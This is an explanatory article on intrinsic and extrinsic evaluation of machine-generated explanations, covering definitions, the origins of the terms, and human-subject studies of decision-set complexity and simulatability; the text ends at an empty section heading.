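# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of machine-generated explanations

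## What do intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of an explanation mean?

Many AI systems give an explanation along with each output. A lender's system may list the rules behind a refusal, and a medical system may mark the part of a scan that weighed most in a diagnosis. People want these explanations because they have to act on the outputs but can't follow the computation, which can combine millions of numbers to reach one answer. Researchers have two ways to test whether an explanation is useful to its reader. In an intrinsic evaluation, people answer questions using the explanation alone, such as whether the output follows from the rules shown. In an extrinsic evaluation, they combine the explanation with what they know about the world to do a further task, such as catching the system's mistakes.

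Explanations take several forms. Rules link conditions on the input to an output, such as "if the income is below 30,000, refuse", and a set of these rules is called a decision set. Highlighted inputs are the words, pixels or form entries that contributed most to the output. Similar examples are cases from the model's training data that resemble the new case or most influenced the model's answer. Written reasons explain the output in ordinary prose.

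One system can offer several of these at once. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, highlighted the key words of each question for players of a trivia game and showed them passages from the training data that supported the computer's guess. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, compares two explanations of a model that estimates a smoker's risk of lung cancer. One lists the inputs and the result, and the other is a sentence saying that fifty years of smoking put the man at risk even though he has no family history of the disease. The list is closer to how the model works, but Reiter expects people to understand the sentence better.

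### The two kinds of task

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) start from the premise that an explanation is usable only in relation to a task. They define an intrinsic task as one that relies on the explanation alone, and an extrinsic task as one that also relies on other facts about the environment. "Alone" is a little loose, since the person usually sees the input and output too. Their two examples of intrinsic tasks are verification, in which a person judges whether an output is consistent with the input and the explanation, and counterfactual reasoning, in which the person works out what change to the input would have led to a different output. In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, some of the same researchers (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added simulation, in which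 the person predicts the output.

Their extrinsic examples are safety and trust. For safety, the experimenter tests whether the explanation, together with observations of the world, helps the person recognise that the system is about to make a mistake. For trust, the experimenter checks whether the person's confidence in the system increases.

A small invented case shows where the line falls. A bank's system decides on loans by three rules and prints them as its explanation:

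1. Income of 30,000 or more, and no missed payments in the past year: approve.
2. Income of 30,000 or more, and at least one missed payment in the past year: refuse.
3. Income below 30,000: refuse.

One applicant's record gives an income of 24,000 and no missed payments. The output is "refuse".

To verify this output, a loan officer reads the income, finds that only rule 3 applies, and sees that the rule leads to a refusal, so the output is consistent. If the screen had shown "approve", the officer would have found a contradiction without knowing anything about the applicant beyond the record. For simulation, the experimenter hides the output and the officer predicts it by following the same steps.

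The counterfactual task comes in two versions. Lage and colleagues name a change and ask whether it would alter the decision. A missed payment would not affect this applicant's refusal, because rule 3 does not consider payments, but with an income of 31,000 rule 1 would apply and the application would be approved. In the version that Narayanan and colleagues describe, the officer has to search the rules unaided for the smallest change that would lead to "approve", which here is an income of at least 30,000.

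A person who had never heard of banks could answer all of these questions, even if nonsense words replaced "income" and "payment". But the answers don't settle the safety question of whether this refusal is a mistake. Suppose that the applicant really earns 42,000 and that a clerk swapped two digits. Every intrinsic answer stays correct, because the refusal does follow from the record. To see the mistake, the officer needs evidence from outside the record, such as a pay slip.

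The explanation becomes useful once the officer has the pay slip. Income alone triggered the refusal, and rule 1 covers someone with an income of 42,000 and no missed payments, so the typing error changed the outcome. Had the true figure been 27,000, the officer could have seen from the same rules that the error made no difference. Reiter says that explanations help people detect mistakes above all when those people have information that the system lacks, as when a doctor can look at the patient but the system has only the medical record.

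A refusal can also be wrong even when the record is right. The applicant may earn 24,000 but have enough savings to repay the loan twice, and no rule mentions savings. In that case the officer needs to know about the savings and have some idea of what makes people repay.

The facts relevant to the trust question go beyond this one applicant. They include how often the bank's clerks mistype an income and how many of the people the system approved went on to repay. An experimenter could measure trust as Narayanan and colleagues define it without any such facts, by asking the officer about it before and after showing the rules. But the answers would not show whether the officer was right to become more confident.

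How useful an explanation is also depends on who reads it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that loan officers mainly want the right lending decision, that applicants may care more about how the model decides and where it errs, so that they can appeal, and that auditors want to know whether the model and its errors comply with the law. In the invented case, the applicant knows the true income, so the three rules that give the officer no reason to object would let the applicant spot the error at once.

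### Why spotting a mistake takes outside knowledge

The loan case is an instance of a general result that Chen and colleagues proved. They write *f* for the true relation between inputs and correct answers, and *g* for the model's relation between inputs and outputs. The model's error on an input X is *z*(X), which equals 1 if *f*(X) ≠ *g*(X) and 0 otherwise. In the loan case, *g* is the three rules, and *f* might be whether an applicant would repay. Verification, simulation and counterfactual questions all concern *g*, but the safety question concerns *z*, which nobody can work out without some knowledge of *f*.

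Their first theorem shows that an explanation computed from *g* can improve a person's understanding of *g* if the person does not see the output. Their second theorem shows that such an explanation cannot improve the understanding of *f* or *z* of someone who sees the output, beyond what the output already provides, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

Common explanation methods, such as highlights and counterfactual examples, derive everything they show from *g*. Given the input and *g*, the explanation is therefore statistically independent of the correct answer and adds no information about it. Chen and colleagues' proof also assumes that *g*(X) is the model's best guess, so the explanation can't contain a better answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than copy the model's output.

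How much an explanation helps someone spot errors depends on what they already know. In one example, an alien who understands no human language sorts articles by topic. If the system highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string with the sports category, but cannot tell whether the association is right. A person who already knows the correct answer can see an error from the output alone, so an explanation adds nothing for that case. Explanations are useful between these extremes, when a person knows enough to find a reason suspicious but not enough to judge the output without seeing that reason.

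Such knowledge can lead readers to reject a sound reason for a prediction. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helped distinguish fake reviews from real ones, partly because the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. Most people would still object to a detector that relied on that word.

This theory takes the input as given and looks for faults in the model, so it does not quite cover the typing error. Its logic still applies, because rules computed from a model contain no information from a pay slip.

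### Why extrinsic tasks matter more and are harder to run

Narayanan and colleagues call performance on extrinsic tasks "ultimately what we care about", but they do not argue the point at length. An argument was already available in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hold that people need explanations when they cannot fully state what they require of a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every kind of unfairness a lender should avoid. Where such a list exists, engineers can test the system against it directly and skip the explanation. People therefore need explanations because of what the system's builders left out, and a test of the explanation alone cannot show whether it helps people find those omissions.

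*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), takes a similar position from the engineering side. It treats an explanation as an intermediate step towards a goal, such as repairing a model or deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis, and says that evaluations should take that goal into account. On this view, even a test of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output) covers only the intermediate step.

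The outside facts that make extrinsic tasks worthwhile also make them difficult. Narayanan and colleagues say that an experimenter has to ensure that all participants have similar knowledge and assumptions about the environment. For example, two officers might see the same three rules, but only one might know that the clerks at this branch often swap digits. If only that officer catches the mistake, the experimenter learns little about the rules. Lage and colleagues add that people may bring different assumptions to the same task in different domains, for example because one decision feels riskier than another.

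The second reason is that people can misjudge what they know. Narayanan and colleagues warn that it may be possible to raise or lower users' trust in a system independently of its accuracy. Feng and Boyd-Graber describe the reverse problem, in which a user who distrusts the model and ignores it will perform the same whether its explanations are good or bad.

Narayanan and colleagues responded by studying verification, the simplest of the intrinsic tasks, and by inventing aliens so that participants would have no prior knowledge of their tastes and illnesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber instead had players compete at a real game with whatever knowledge and suspicion they had, and they regard trust as part of the cooperation they set out to measure. They describe intrinsic evaluation as more direct but limited, which seems fair.

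### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers first used the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to evaluate language technology, before the study of machine explanations began. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, reviewed how their field tested its programs and concluded that testers needed to take proper account of the programs' tasks and settings. Their 1996 book of the same title defines the two terms, and *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a talk by Karen Sparck Jones, quotes the definitions. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's own objective, while extrinsic criteria relate to its function, meaning its role in a larger set-up that includes its users and surroundings.

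The book uses translation as an example. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one. If the editors are counted as part of the system being tested, the speed with which the program and editors together produce a finished translation becomes an intrinsic criterion, and the extrinsic one is the value of that translation to somebody who wants to scan the literature.

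The line between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation therefore depends on what the tester counts as part of the system being tested. In the loan case, that system consists of the record, the rules and the output. A bank that also counted data entry would regard a mistyped income as an internal fault.

Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, apply the distinction to programs that write text. They imagine a program that turns numerical forecasts into written weather reports, which engineers use to plan drilling and maintenance on an offshore oil platform. Intrinsic evaluation tests whether the report is readable and matches the numbers, while extrinsic evaluation tests whether the engineers plan well with it. A fluent, accurate report could still fail the extrinsic test, for instance by making it hard to find the hour at which the wind becomes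 too strong for the crane.

Extrinsic studies require time, money, enough suitable users, and control over anything else that might influence them. Gatt and Krahmer illustrate these difficulties with two programs that summarised the records of newborn babies in intensive care. Researchers tested the earlier program, BT-45, away from the ward. Doctors and nurses read summaries of old data and chose clinical actions, which the researchers compared with the choices of senior specialists. The later program, BT-Nurse, ran on the ward with live data, but ethical considerations ruled out a test based on real decisions, so the researchers collected nurses' opinions of the summaries, including how useful they seemed.

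Sparck Jones herself came to think that her field had leaned too far towards intrinsic evaluation. The message of *Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001) is "Don't look at the system, look at its role". One of her examples is speech recognition, where the standard score counts wrong words in a transcript. That score is a poor guide for someone who wants to search a collection of recordings, because an index usually discards word order and small grammatical words.

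The terms changed meaning slightly when researchers began applying them to explanations. Researchers on text generation apply intrinsic measures to the text, often by computer, whereas Narayanan and colleagues use "intrinsic" for a task that a person carries out with the explanation. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) records another pair of names used in language research, "application-free" for intrinsic and "application-driven" for extrinsic.

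### Three levels of realism

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations differently, by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often laypeople, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher scores explanations by a chosen formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs a model uses. Application-grounded evaluation is the most expensive of the three, and it is rare in research on language models, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

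An evaluation's realism and its need for outside facts can vary separately, so the human-grounded and application-grounded levels need not correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples do suggest such a correspondence. They place simulation and counterfactual questions at the human-grounded level, where they want the result to depend only on the quality of the explanation, and they mention identifying errors at the application-grounded level.

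| | The explanation suffices | The task also needs facts about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | A salesperson confirms that a recommendation fits the customer's stated preferences | A loan officer compares refusals with applicants' pay slips |
| People, simplified task | A volunteer checks the invented refusal against the three rules | A volunteer receives the three rules and an invented pay slip, and looks for the mistake |

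The salesperson example comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who use it as a practical setting for verification. Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia study belongs in the upper right cell, and they describe it as both extrinsic and application-grounded. Functionally-grounded evaluation does not fit in the table because it involves no person performing a task.

Keeping the two divisions separate matters when interpreting the evidence. A researcher who compares volunteers checking invented loan refusals with loan officers looking for real errors has changed the participants, the stakes and the need for outside facts. If an explanation does well with the volunteers and badly with the officers, the researcher cannot tell which change was responsible. The lower right cell is valuable because it adds the outside fact while keeping the rest of the laboratory setup the same.

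### Other meanings of "intrinsic"

In the same literature, "intrinsic" can also describe a model rather than how it is tested. An "intrinsically interpretable" model is one that people can follow by design. Mucsányi and colleagues give decision trees and sparse linear models (sums over a few inputs) as examples. If the three loan rules are the bank's whole system, it is intrinsically interpretable, but the officer with the pay slip is still doing an extrinsic task. If the rules only approximate a neural network, the officer can still check outputs against them, but the network may not always follow them.

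Some researchers also call an evaluation intrinsic when they compute a property of the explanation without any participants. Feng and Boyd-Graber use the word this way for a common check on highlights, which treats the weights of a simpler, inspectable model as the correct answer. They note that the check works only where the simple model performs about as well as the complex one. This check is functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's three-level classification.

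A third use concerns the source of a person's trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), extrinsic trust comes from how people have tested a system, and intrinsic trust comes from the system's decision process. An officer who relies on the loan system because of its repayment record has extrinsic trust, even if they have never seen an explanation.

### Explanations meant to persuade

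Narayanan and colleagues say in a footnote that their definition excludes explanations meant to persuade rather than inform. They cite Herman (2017), *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which proposes distinguishing descriptive from persuasive explanations.

The footnote matters because persuasion can be a legitimate extrinsic goal in text generation. Gatt and Krahmer's examples include letters that urge smokers to quit. If trust means only a rise in confidence, a purely persuasive explanation can pass the test. Suppose the bank replaced its three rules with a warm paragraph about its long experience and careful methods. The officer might well become more confident in the refusal, even though the bank still had the applicant's income wrong.

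## How are explanation-only tasks tested on people?

Researchers at Harvard and Google ran two linked sets of experiments on intrinsic tasks. In both, online participants answered questions about a decision set. The researchers made the rules longer or more complex and recorded how much slower, less accurate or less satisfied people became. Narayanan and colleagues (2018) tested only verification, and Lage and colleagues (2019) added simulation and counterfactual questions.

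### Recipes and medicines for aliens

The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe setting, the system had learned what each alien likes to eat in various circumstances, such as at the weekend. In the medicine setting, it had learned which drugs suit each alien's symptoms. A simplified recipe question might have these rules:

1. Coughing or checking the news → windy
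2. Weekend and windy → fruit and grains
3. Weekend and laughing → dairy or vegetables

The screen shows that it is the weekend and the alien is coughing, and the system recommends strawberries and rice. To verify this, a participant works out that coughing counts as "windy", that rule 2 therefore calls for fruit and grains, and that the meal contains one of each, so the output is consistent. In a simulation question, the recommendation is missing, and the participant ticks foods that would satisfy the alien. In a counterfactual question, one observation changes, say from "coughing" to "laughing", and the participant judges whether the alien's satisfaction with strawberries and rice would change too. In this example it would, because rule 3 now applies.

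Participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge because they had no idea which medicines suit aliens. Each question also involved a new alien, which let the researchers change the rules every time and discouraged participants from assuming that one alien's tastes applied to the next.

Participants still needed some outside knowledge, such as that rice is a grain, so the researchers put a dictionary on the screen that listed the members of every category. They also gave each drug the same first letter as its class (the antibiotics were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin) to make the drugs about as easy to handle as the foods.

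The two settings differed in their apparent stakes, since a bad prescription could kill someone while a bad meal is only unpleasant. The researchers kept the logical structure of the rules the same and changed only the words, so they could attribute any difference in the results to the setting.

The researchers wrote the rules behind the recommendations by hand instead of using a real machine learning system. They imitated rules that an algorithm might learn, but could vary one property while holding the others constant. An algorithm that produced a longer set of rules would probably also change how wide the lines were and how often each term appeared.

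This control limited the variety of the materials. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote one decision set for each combination of conditions, as they explain in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the published version of the 2019 study. Their test of length therefore used six decision sets, and a quirk in one could look like an effect of its length. The same quirk would appear in both settings, since both used the same structures.

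### What the researchers varied and measured

Each study consisted of six experiments, one for each of three properties in each of the two settings:

- **Length.** The decision set had 2, 6 or 10 lines in 2018, and 2, 5 or 10 in 2019. The researchers also varied the output side of each rule, which listed either two or five items.
- **Newly defined concepts**, which both papers call "cognitive chunks". In the example above, "windy" is such a concept. The number ranged from one to five. The researchers either gave each concept a name and a line of its own, or left it unnamed and wrote it out wherever it was needed, as in "weekend and (coughing or checking the news) → fruit and grains".
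- **Repeated terms.** The alien's circumstances or symptoms appeared in the rules up to five times each. More appearances meant more places to look for the rule that applied.

The first measure was response time, from when the question appeared until the participant submitted an answer. The second was accuracy. The third was satisfaction. Participants in 2018 rated the quality of each explanation from one to ten, and those in 2019 rated how hard each explanation was to use from one (very easy) to five (very hard).

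All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They completed a tutorial and a round of practice questions, and anyone who made a mistake got a second round. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who failed both rounds and a handful of people who spent many minutes on a single question. Narayanan and colleagues kept 452 of the 600 people they recruited, and Lage and colleagues kept 367 of 900.

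### What an extra line costs

Both teams summarised their results with regressions. A regression weight for response time is the estimated number of extra seconds a question takes when one property increases by one unit and the other properties in the analysis stay the same. In the 2018 recipe experiment, the weight for lines was 3.77, so going from 2 lines to 10 added about 30 seconds.

Such a weight is an average, so it counts the third line and the tenth as adding the same amount of time. It describes differences within a person, because the researchers subtracted each participant's mean time before the analysis. It covers only the questions that participants answered correctly.

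The table gives the change in response time in seconds. An asterisk marks a weight that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the rules | 2018 recipe | 2018 medicine | 2019 recipe | 2019 medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.77* | +3.30* | +1.01 | +1.17* |
| One more item on the output side | +1.34 | +1.68 | +1.57 | +2.35* |
| One more new concept | +8.44* | +4.60* | +5.88* | +6.04* |
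| Concepts left unnamed | −15.3* | −11.8* | −7.93* | −13.0* |
| One more repetition | +2.40* | +2.13 | +0.88 | +1.90 |

Nearly every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but the size of the effect varied the most for added lines. In 2019, each extra line added only about one second, so the same increase from 2 lines to 10 added eight or nine seconds instead of thirty.

Several differences between the studies could account for the drop. In the 2019 test of length, each of the alien's circumstances or symptoms appeared exactly three times in the rules, however many lines there were, so a longer decision set gave people no more matches to check. Narayanan and colleagues describe no such control for their test of length. The participants who remained in 2019 were a more select group and had more practice, since they answered 18 questions instead of 12 and met each logical structure three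 times in different words. The 2019 weight also averages over three tasks, although Lage and colleagues found similar trends in all of them. The two teams also used different handwritten rules. Neither study can separate these possible causes, so 3.77 seconds can't be taken as a general estimate of the time each rule adds.

The ranking of the properties is uncertain for the same reason. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts matter most, then length, then repetition. In Narayanan and colleagues' 2018 study, the effects of concepts and length were closer. Across the full range tested, lines added about 30 seconds and concepts about 34 in the recipe setting, but in the medicine setting lines added about 26 seconds and concepts about 18. The comparison was not quite even, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but might only have to scan an extra line. Repetition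 came last in both studies.

The text and table in the 2019 paper are also inconsistent about length. According to the preprint's text, the number of lines had a significant effect on time only in the recipe setting, but its table gives p-values of 0.00001 for medicine and 0.003 for recipes. The corrected threshold for the study's 66 tests is about 0.0008, so only the medicine result is significant. The published version by Lage and colleagues repeats both the sentence and the table. An earlier workshop version, in which they reported only recipe data, shows that the table is right and the text swapped the two settings. Its weight for lines is 1.01 with a p-value of 0.003, which matches the "Recipe" column in the later table.

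The same swap seems to affect two other sentences in the paper, one on how long counterfactual questions took and one on whether people found unnamed concepts easier to use. The swap has little effect on the conclusions because the weights for length are almost the same in both settings.

### Why named concepts slowed people down

Both teams had expected names to help. They cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, and that a group can count as one item. For example, the string CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. By the same reasoning, a reader who has learned that "windy" means "coughing or checking the news" should be able to work with one idea instead of two.

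In all four experiments on concepts, people instead answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the concepts in full without naming them.

Part of the reason is that each named concept needs an extra line for its definition. The decision sets contained three concepts on average, so naming them added about three lines. By the 2018 estimates of time per line, three lines would add about 11 seconds in the recipe setting, out of a difference of 15, and about 10 out of 12 in the medicine setting. By the 2019 estimates, they would add only 3 or 4 seconds, out of differences of 8 and 13. These calculations are rough, since the time per line comes from different participants and rules, but they suggest that the extra lines don't explain the whole difference.

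Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to work out an answer from one long line rather than look up a definition in another, and that definitions may make the rules harder to scan. They also ask whether the result would hold if the concept were more familiar or appeared more often. The question seems apt because "CIA" helps a reader who already knows it, but "windy" is an arbitrary label for an alien that coughs or checks the news. Participants had to learn the label and used it only once or twice before moving on to another alien. A doctor who uses the same system every day would have far more time to benefit from a well-chosen name. Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Schmid and colleagues, who found that recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

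More recently, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested explanations on 99 participants, who learned to classify invented types of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each type, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens with no explanation shown. Some explanations grouped equivalent details without naming the group, as in "water or mud". Others left out details that made no difference to the answer, and some did both.

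People who saw grouped details classified more accurately than people who saw the full explanation. Those who saw explanations that were both grouped and trimmed also answered faster. So a group can be useful without a name, which fits the surprising result described earlier. But Saribatur and colleagues did not compare named groups with unnamed ones, and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). Their participants also had to remember the rule, while the Harvard and Google participants could read it as they answered.

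### Accuracy and satisfaction

Complexity had much less effect on accuracy than on time. In the 2018 experiments, only two effects on accuracy were clear, both in the medicine setting. Accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully, but their experiments could not test this. In the 2019 experiments, none of the three properties had a significant effect on accuracy.

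Other experiments have found mixed effects of complexity. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through three types of model by hand: decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums of the inputs) and small neural networks. They counted the arithmetic and logical operations that each answer required. People took longer when there were more operations for all three types, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared simpler and more complex explanations of two neural networks and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, they tested a narrow range of complexity, with two levels in the simpler decision trees and three in the more complex ones.

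Satisfaction ratings mostly followed the same pattern as response times. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered the rating by a little under a fifth of a point, so eight more lines lowered it by about one and a half points out of ten. In the 2019 study, each new concept raised the difficulty rating by about a fifth of a point out of five.

### Why counterfactual questions were harder

The type of question mattered more than most changes to the rules. In the 2019 experiments, counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people made more mistakes on them. In the medicine experiment on length, the accuracy weight for a counterfactual question was −1.41 on a logarithmic scale, which means the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. Someone who would get 90% of the simulation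 questions right would get about 69% of the counterfactual ones right.

The gap is more striking because guessing should have narrowed it. A counterfactual question has two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time, while in a simulation question people had to pick suitable foods or drugs from a list.

Counterfactual questions are difficult largely because the participant has to judge whether the original recommendation satisfies the alien, judge it again after the change, and compare the two answers. The changed observation always led to a new line of the rules, so there was no shortcut. Lage and colleagues think that people probably simulated the system first, even when the question asked for something else, and then did the extra checking. That would also explain why verification was generally slower than simulation. Question order may have contributed to the gap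 between verification and simulation, because participants always answered a verification question first, then a simulation question, then a counterfactual one. It can't explain why the counterfactual questions were slow, since participants had had the most practice by then.

Slack and colleagues found the reverse for time. People answered their "what if" questions much faster than they did simulation tasks, and for decision trees were equally accurate on both, at about 77%. But the "what if" questions were easier by design, because participants had just run the model on nearly the same input, and for the arithmetic models their earlier calculations were still on the screen. They also only had to give the new output, without comparing two judgements. Even so, on neural networks they were right 54% of the time, no better than chance.

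People struggle most when they have to find the change themselves. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to alter one property of a wine so that the system would classify it differently. Participants who had learned from decision trees succeeded in only 26.8% of the trials, although they could predict 74.8% of the system's outputs with the tree on the screen. This was partly because the trees only approximated the neural network, so a change that crossed the threshold in the tree did not always cross the one in the network. Handwritten rules for aliens avoid this problem because the rules are the whole system.

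### How the method shaped the results

The accuracy results are hard to interpret because both studies excluded many participants. Narayanan and colleagues dropped a quarter of their recruits, and Lage and colleagues dropped 59%. Both teams describe the practice test partly as a way to remove people who were rushing through for the money. But in the published version of their paper, Lage and colleagues also concede that the tasks, which they had designed with expert users in mind, were hard for laypeople, and that some of those excluded might have learned with more training.

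The results don't show how many of the excluded participants were careless and how many were confused. If many were confused, the experiments measured the effect of complexity on the people best able to cope with it. The small effects on accuracy would then be weak evidence about the general public, though they might still be a fair guide to trained staff. The problem persists in later work, where Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a comprehension test that excluded 300 people and kept 340.

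The instructions also meant that difficulty mainly affected response times rather than accuracy. Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could slow down when the rules got complicated and still find the right answer. When the researchers tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question blank. Lage and colleagues therefore expect that, under a deadline, explanations that take longer to use would lead to more errors. An extra twenty seconds may matter to a doctor in an emergency room even if it is trivial for a bank's auditor.

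Participants in 2019 received a flat $3 for an experiment that took 19.42 minutes on average, or about $9 an hour. Someone who finished in ten minutes earned twice that rate. Slow questions therefore lowered participants' hourly pay, and Lage and colleagues note that participants may have rated these questions as harder partly for that reason. This weakens the paper's suggestion that researchers could save effort by asking people how difficult an explanation is instead of timing them.

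In the 2019 study, 21 effects were significant in at least one setting. For 19 of them, the estimates for both settings clearly pointed the same way, and for the other two, one setting was inconclusive. This agreement is good evidence that the apparent stakes made little difference to how people processed the rules. However, the study did not test real stakes, since the risk of poisoning was fictional. The second setting also could not show whether the results would hold for other rules, because the logical structures were identical in both settings.

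### The case for starting with controlled tasks

Both teams knew they were studying a simplified problem and argued that it was the right place to start. Most earlier user studies had compared a new form of explanation with a rival. Narayanan and colleagues point out that such comparisons rarely show which property made one explanation better, so their results are hard to apply elsewhere. Studies within a particular application have the same weakness, because the explanation, the task and the users all change from one study to the next. Experiments that vary one property at a time are more likely to find general principles, like those that already guide user interface design.

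The results could also help people who build these systems. A short decision set is easy to read but may describe a complicated model badly. Builders who know which kinds of complexity burden readers least can add detail there and make the explanation more faithful. Researchers had worked to keep rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. The published version by Lage and colleagues suggests that this effort would be better directed at length and at how the rules introduce new concepts. The advice about repetition looks safer than the advice about length, because the effect of each added line on readers changed so much between the two studies.

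Lage and colleagues also propose that future studies of how well people can follow a model could use simulation alone, since it ordered the properties the same way as the counterfactual task and takes less effort. This is reasonable for comparing decision sets, but it would not measure how often people get counterfactual questions wrong, which matters if a rejected applicant needs to know what to change.

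Because the tasks are about aliens, participants can't use real-world knowledge to question a rule, a limitation that the published paper's opening example illustrates. A well-known model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real in the data, but only because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A reader who knows about asthma could question that rule. Lage and colleagues therefore leave it to future work to connect these basic tasks with finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model.

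Later researchers have adapted the design to get closer to such decisions. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did so in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave participants a treatment plan for each sick alien, again written as rules, and asked them to prescribe one medicine. Some participants also received a recommendation from an AI system, with an intermediate symptom as its explanation. Since the treatment plan determined the right answer, participants could catch bad advice without any medical knowledge. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when they saw it before deciding for themselves than when it was presented in the other ways tested. The researchers found no such difference without time pressure.

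## Can people predict a real model from its explanations?

In the alien experiments, the system consisted entirely of the rules shown on the screen. A neural network contains no such list of rules, so a separate method has to derive an explanation, which may simplify or misdescribe the network. Studies of trained models also tend to use material that participants already know something about, such as film reviews, people's incomes and photographs of animals. Both differences change what a simulation task measures.

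### Subtracting what people could guess anyway

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a participant has to predict its label for "a dull, clumsy film". Anyone who reads English will guess "negative" and will usually match the model, because the model is usually right. The review model in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who judged every review correctly would predict about 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. With such material, simulation is no longer a purely intrinsic task, because participants can use their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation.

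Researchers use the word "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs. To find out what an explanation adds to it, they need to compare two groups of predictions:

gain = (share of outputs predicted correctly with explanations) − (share predicted correctly without them)

For example, suppose people predict 80 of 100 outputs of one model with explanation A, and 66 of 100 outputs of a different model with explanation B. If people with no explanation predict 78 of the first model's outputs and 54 of the second's, the gain is 2 points for A and 12 for B, so B helps more even though A has the higher raw score.

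To make guessing less rewarding, Hase and Bansal also chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, and they told participants this. Someone who always gave the true answer would then match the model only 50% of the time.

### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two kinds of neural network. One classified excerpts from film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five types of explanation:

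- **LIME** approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and shows the five words or entries that it selects, with their weights.
- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model very probably gives the same output.
- **Prototype** shows the most similar case among a set that the model learned during training.
- **Decision Boundary** shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
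- **Composite** combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with it.

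Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten were tested twice, and 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained after exclusions. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with an asterisk marking p < 0.05. The first two columns combine both types of test, and the last two combine both datasets, so all four draw on the same responses.

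| | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains are statistically significant, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 tests. The study was also too small to show that the other explanations were useless. Each combination of explanation and dataset had about four tests, and most margins of error were between 8 and 11 points. LIME's gain on incomes, for example, could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points.

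Individual items suggest why some explanations failed. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its output after an edit that changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and altered two other words. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" led to a positive output. The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for a prediction. The output became negative, and only 7 of the 13 responses given with explanations were right.

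### When the explanation gives away the answer

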